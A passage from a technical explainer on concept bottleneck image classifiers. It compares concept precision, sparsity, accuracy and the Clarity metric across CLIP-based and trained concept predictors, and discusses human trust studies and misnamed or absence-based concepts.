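The hybrid model also responded better to interventions. For each species, it shared an average of 4.31 of its five highest-weighted concepts with the model with little leakage. Two training runs of the low-leakage model shared 4.45, so the difference is within normal variation. Without the added term, the overlap was 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that there is no reason, on the usual measures, to call the leaky model less interpretable.

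The five largest weights may be the same, but the hybrid model is 26 points more accurate, and that gain depends on 500 unnamed units. An auditor cannot list what those units respond to, and the overlap does not show how much of a decision they account for.

His argument about incomplete concepts is still useful for reading the results of sparse heads. Five properties, scored without leaked information, will often fail to separate one bird species from 199 others. If a model with such short lists is as accurate as the black box, an auditor should ask where the extra information comes from. A hybrid model shows part of the answer, because the auditor can add up the contributions of the unnamed units and compare them with those of the named concepts. When the same information leaks through a score called "yellow skin", it counts as an explained part of the decision.

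## Do the few remaining concepts mean what their names say?

A concept score can leak class information and still correctly indicate whether the named concept is present. A more basic fault is a high score when the named concept is absent from the image.

A misnamed concept can make a short rule false without making it harder to read. Suppose the lemon row has only two weights, 0.9 on "yellow colour" and 0.7 on "citrus fruit", but the "yellow colour" score actually rises with bright sunlight. The row still describes the head's arithmetic correctly, but an auditor who concludes that the model recognises lemons by their colour is wrong. The sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because it depends only on the weights and not on whether the scores match the images.

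### Counting the listed concepts that are present

Detecting the fault takes images in which people have marked the concepts. Panousis and Marcos used two such collections. One is CUB, with human labels for 312 attributes on each bird photograph. The other is SUN, with 14,340 photographs of 700 kinds of scene and labels for 102 attributes. They measure three quantities:

- Sparsity, $S$, is the average share of the vocabulary that is inactive on an image.
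- Concept precision, $P$, is the average share of a model's active concepts that are really present in the image. An image with no active concepts counts as 0.
- Accuracy, $A$, is the share of images that the model classifies correctly.

They combine the three in a measure called Clarity, the harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{S}+\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{A}}$$

One of their photographs shows a cactus wren with 34 of the 312 attributes present. The model with the highest Clarity had 12 active concepts, and 6 of them were present, so its sparsity was 0.96 and its precision 0.50. The model type with the highest accuracy on CUB in the comparison had 27 active concepts, and 2 of them were present, for a precision of 0.07. Picking 27 attributes at random would give about three that are present.

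Many papers report binary accuracy instead, the share of all "present" and "absent" answers that are correct. This hides the problem, because a model that marked every attribute as absent would score 89% on the cactus wren.

Clarity is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if any one part is low. A model with a sparsity of 0.96, an accuracy of 0.76 and a precision of 0.18 has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a Clarity of only 0.38. Clarity can still rank a more accurate model above a more precise one. In the same study, an ordinary CBM with a precision of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.62 had a Clarity of 0.63, while a gated model with a lower precision, 0.54, reached 0.72 because its accuracy was 0.77. An auditor who mainly wants true reasons would choose the ordinary CBM, despite its lower Clarity.

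Sparsity expressed as a share is also a poor guide to the length of an explanation. A value of 0.96 leaves about 12 active concepts out of 312, but about 180 out of 4,505. The three parts are therefore more useful separately than combined.

### Accurate, sparse and mostly wrong

Panousis and Marcos compared concept scores from a predictor trained on the human attribute labels with scores from CLIP's similarity between the image and the attribute's name. On top of each, they trained the three gates described earlier, which select concepts separately for each image. The CUB results below use the larger of two CLIP backbones, and the number of active concepts is calculated from the sparsity.

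| Source of concept scores | Gate | Accuracy (%) | Active concepts per image | Precision (%) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | l1 | 68.8 | 8 | 17.5 | 0.37 |
| CLIP | l0 | 83.2 | 51 | 15.3 | 0.33 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4 | 14 | 18.2 | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor | l1 | 77.3 | 18 | 47.4 | 0.67 |
| Trained predictor | l0 | 80.0 | 49 | 33.9 | 0.56 |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5 | 11 | 53.8 | 0.72 |

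The two Bernoulli models are about equally accurate and similarly sparse. With the trained predictor, about 6 of the 11 active concepts are present in the photograph, compared with only 2 or 3 of 14 with CLIP. Marking nearly every attribute as active gives a precision of about 11%, so the CLIP models do little better than chance.

The scene photographs show the same pattern. The best precision was 34.5% with the trained predictor and 15.2% with CLIP, although the CLIP model was more accurate, at 60.2% against 56.4%.

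CLIP is poor at detecting these bird attributes. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. CLIP reached 0.54 to 0.57 on CUB, compared with 0.86 to 0.88 for the trained predictor.

The gate probably explains much of how a model built on CLIP's attribute scores can classify three quarters of the birds correctly. It applies its own weights to the backbone's features, and training adjusts those weights to separate the species. The pattern of selected concepts can therefore identify a species whatever the concepts' names are. When Panousis and Marcos kept the 32 attributes with the highest CLIP scores instead of using the gate, accuracy was 43.2% and precision was 17.1%. With the Bernoulli gate, which selected fewer concepts, accuracy was 33 points higher but precision was only one point higher.

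They use "flexibility" to mean a model's freedom to gain accuracy by using the wrong concepts. A stronger backbone doesn't remove it. Moving from the smaller to the larger CLIP backbone raised the Bernoulli model's accuracy from 69.7% to 76.4%, but its precision fell from 19.6% to 18.2%.

The human labels are imperfect too. De Santis and colleagues note that a single non-expert judged each CUB attribute, and that some distinctions, such as a red or a rufous belly, are subjective, so some of the concepts counted as wrong may be right. The trained predictor may also have an advantage because it learned the annotators' habits, but this is unlikely to explain a threefold difference in precision.

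### Does a shorter list contain fewer wrong names?

Panousis and Marcos tested the effect of shortening the list by itself by keeping only the highest-scoring attributes on each CUB photograph and retraining the head.

| Attributes kept | Precision, predictor (%) | Accuracy, predictor (%) | Precision, CLIP (%) | Accuracy, CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38.3 | 70.8 | 14.1 | 50.6 |
| 32 | 54.7 | 60.7 | 17.1 | 43.2 |
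| 16 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 19.2 | 34.2 |
| 4 | 80.3 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 21.7 |

Cutting the list from 64 attributes to 4 doubles the trained predictor's precision, because its highest scores are its most reliable. With CLIP, nearly four in five of the remaining names are still wrong. Shortening the list makes it much more accurate only if the scores already correspond to the named attributes.

Models with sparse heads have the same problem. Panousis and Marcos rebuilt Label-free CBM with the CUB attributes as its vocabulary and counted a concept as active if its absolute contribution to the predicted class passed a threshold. When about 32 concepts were active per photograph, 15% of them were present in the bird. When about 5 were active, 19% were present, or one per photograph on average, and accuracy had fallen from 74% to 39%.

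Varying the strength of the elastic-net penalty and its mix of squared and absolute-value terms changed the post-hoc CBM's sparsity and accuracy considerably, but precision stayed at 10–11%, which is chance level.

These tests are somewhat unfair to the older models, which Panousis and Marcos acknowledge were designed for large vocabularies. Using absolute contributions also penalises correct reasoning from a concept's absence. If a low score for "black wings" rightly supports classifying a white bird, the concept counts as active but is not present, so it lowers precision.

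LM4CV shows the same weakness, and the evidence for it does not depend on this count. In the comparison by Srivastava and colleagues, LM4CV's phrase about pelican tails was among the five concepts left for all three birds.

### When a vision-language model supplies the labels

Low precision could come from CLIP or from the way a CBM uses it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on the same vocabularies, which makes the effect of the concept labels easier to see. The ordinary CBM learned from the true concept labels, Label-free CBM from CLIP, and VLG-CBM from the object detector Grounding DINO.

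They used 112 of the CUB attributes and two other datasets. In CelebA, the models predict a celebrity's gender from 39 facial attributes. In Shapes3D, the models predict whether a computer-generated object is a red pill. The class score below is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The concept score is an AUC averaged over concepts.

| Dataset | Model | Class F1 | Concept AUC |
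|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Ordinary CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| CUB | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| CelebA | Ordinary CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| CelebA | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Shapes3D | Ordinary CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3D | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Shapes3D | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 |

On CUB, Label-free CBM predicts the species about as well as the ordinary CBM, but its concepts are far less accurate. On CelebA, both models without human labels predict the class slightly better than the ordinary CBM but predict the concepts much worse. A developer who compared only class predictions on CelebA would therefore pick a model with worse explanations.

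The AUC values are safer for ranking models than for comparing them with guessing. CLIP's own scores have an AUC of 0.25 on CUB in this study but at least 0.54 in Panousis and Marcos's study. The attribute sets differ, and the two teams may also have calculated AUC differently.

VLG-CBM's good result on the bird dataset CUB shows that automatic labels can work. Debole and colleagues attribute it to Grounding DINO, whose labels agreed well with human labels on CUB, with a recall of 0.90. On CelebA, Grounding DINO's recall was only 0.54, so an auditor can't assume that a labelling method checked on one dataset will produce accurate concepts on another.

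### Do people trust explanations with true concepts?

Panousis and Marcos tested whether readers respond to these differences. They recruited 50 participants online and collected explanations from eight models for the same 100 CUB photographs. Each participant judged 30 explanations. The display listed up to 70 active concepts, with contributions in green if they supported the prediction and in red if they opposed it. Participants used only this information to rate whether the model had classified the image correctly, from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). A model's trust score is its average rating.

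The models with a trained predictor averaged 0.79. Those with CLIP scores averaged −0.03, so participants were on balance undecided about them. Across models, trust correlated with the measures as follows.

| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Concept precision | 0.94 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 |

Panousis and Marcos conclude that Clarity matches human trust better than its separate parts do. But each correlation appears to rest on only eight averages, one per model, which is too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.97 from one of 0.94. The models also form two groups that differ greatly in trust and precision, so any measure that separates the groups will correlate strongly with trust. The difference between the groups is the firmer result, and it suggests that people trust a model more when more of its listed concepts are true.

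Trust helps an auditor only if it is higher when the model is right. The study reports average trust, but not how often participants correctly judged whether a classification was right. Participants did not trust the more accurate models more and, if anything, trusted them less. Correctly identified concepts also don't guarantee a correct class, since "black wings" and "cone beak" describe many species.

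### Rating concepts by their top images

ImageNet has no human labels for thousands of concepts, so Oikarinen and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge the names directly. For each of the 4,505 concepts in their ImageNet model, three workers saw the ten validation images with the highest scores and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the name described these images. For comparison, workers also rated the 2,048 features of the ordinary backbone, which software had named.

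| | Named concepts | Ordinary features |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.91 | 3.65 |
| Ratings of "agree" or "strongly agree" (%) | 76.4 | 65.2 |
| Ratings of "disagree" or "strongly disagree" (%) | 13.5 | 20.1 |

The named concepts did only modestly better. If 13.5% of the concepts in a typical row had unsuitable names, a class with 35 concepts would have about five such concepts. The workers may also have been generous. Four of the paper's authors, who rated a sample without knowing which model each item came from, gave the named concepts an average of 3.66, while the workers gave the same sample 3.93.

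Top images are a weak test of a concept's name because they cover only ten of the 50,000 validation images, while the head uses the concept's score on every image. The ten highest scores for "citrus fruit" could all belong to lemons and oranges even if tennis balls also score well above average. Top images also cannot show whether a concept detects a property or a class that always has that property, as with the detector for a blue-headed species.

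The training method makes the test easier still. Oikarinen and colleagues cube the standardised concept scores and CLIP's standardised scores before comparing them, so that high values count more. An image on which both scores are 3 adds 729 times as much to the match as one on which both are 1. Workers therefore saw the images on which agreement with CLIP had counted most in training. A stricter test would draw images from the whole range of scores and include some deliberately wrong names to measure how often workers accept them.

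### Detecting concepts across more images

De Santis and colleagues used ROC-AUC to test both their own model, M-CBM, and the version of VLG-CBM that checks every image for every concept. The table gives the average ROC-AUC, in percent, over all concepts and over the worst tenth.

| Test set | VLG-CBM, average | VLG-CBM, worst tenth | M-CBM, average | M-CBM, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 62.03 | 45.60 | 90.04 | 79.05 |
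| ISIC2018 | 73.37 | 52.92 | 80.57 | 66.98 |
| ImageNet | not run | not run | 88.90 | 78.36 |

M-CBM is far ahead on birds and moderately ahead on skin lesions. But each model had its own vocabulary and automatic labels, so the gap reflects both concept quality and label quality. De Santis and colleagues suggest that Grounding DINO may label worse than GPT-4.1, especially in medical images. M-CBM's labelled images may also be easier, because its labelling procedure contrasts images that strongly activate a concept's unit in the sparse autoencoder with images that do not activate it, which leaves out many borderline cases.

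High scores also cannot show that GPT-4.1's labels are right. In a separate check on 293 CUB attributes, its labels matched the human ones 69.5% of the time when it was given 25 images at once, as in the main procedure, and 74.0% of the time when it was given one. Errors in the human labels account for some of the disagreement. Labelling the ImageNet images one at a time would have raised the cost from about $370 to $9,250.

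Even when tested against human labels, a predictor can have a good ROC-AUC and still produce many false entries if the concepts are rare. Panousis and Marcos trained a CUB predictor with a ROC-AUC of 0.86, but only 65% of the attributes to which it gave a probability above 50% were present. Most attributes are absent from any one photograph, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many wrong entries. Precision, the share of predicted attributes that are present, is therefore closer than ROC-AUC to what the reader of an explanation needs to know.

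### Names that no photograph can show

Some concept names can be rejected without measuring a score because they don't describe anything visible in the images. In the published bird vocabularies, Debole and colleagues found "a loud, harsh cry" in Label-free CBM, "a loud caw" in VLG-CBM and "song is a trill" in LaBo. They also found names irrelevant to birds, such as "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that language models had proposed "medical report".

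None of the filters in Label-free CBM tests whether a phrase names something visible in a photograph. "A loud, harsh cry" can pass if CLIP matches the phrase to photographs of noisy species. Its score then measures some visible feature of those species, but an auditor can't tell which one from the name. The auditor also can't mark the concept as present or absent in a photograph, and so can't calculate concept precision for it.

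Naming concepts from images reduces the problem but creates another. M-CBM's row for melanocytic nevus, a common mole, includes some unclear names related to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues think these names arose because GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting they added to mark where each concept appeared.

### Reasons based on absence

Rules that rely on missing properties are hard to check for a different reason. In one CIFAR-10 model by Oikarinen and colleagues, the row for "automobile" has negative weights on "a tail" and "a feeder". Cars have neither, but these weights describe other classes more than they describe cars. On CUB, explanations from Label-free CBM use such "NOT" concepts far more often than those from VLG-CBM.

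About a tenth of the CUB attributes are present in a typical photograph, so "NOT" followed by a random attribute is true about 90% of the time. A correct statement of absence is therefore weak evidence that the model detected anything.

The size of the score gives an auditor a better check. Suppose a concept is present in a share $p$ of the training images and the concept layer detects it perfectly, giving 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. After standardisation, these scores become $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For a concept present in 10% of images, they are 3 and −0.33, so its presence contributes three times the weight and its absence can contribute only a third of it.

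A "NOT" concept with a score of −2 is therefore suspicious if the concept is rare. Real scores are continuous and noisy, so some will fall below −0.33. But if "a rosy breast" often scores −2 on some birds and −0.3 on others, and none of them has a rosy breast, the score reflects some other difference between the two groups. An auditor can compare photographs from both groups to find out what that difference is.
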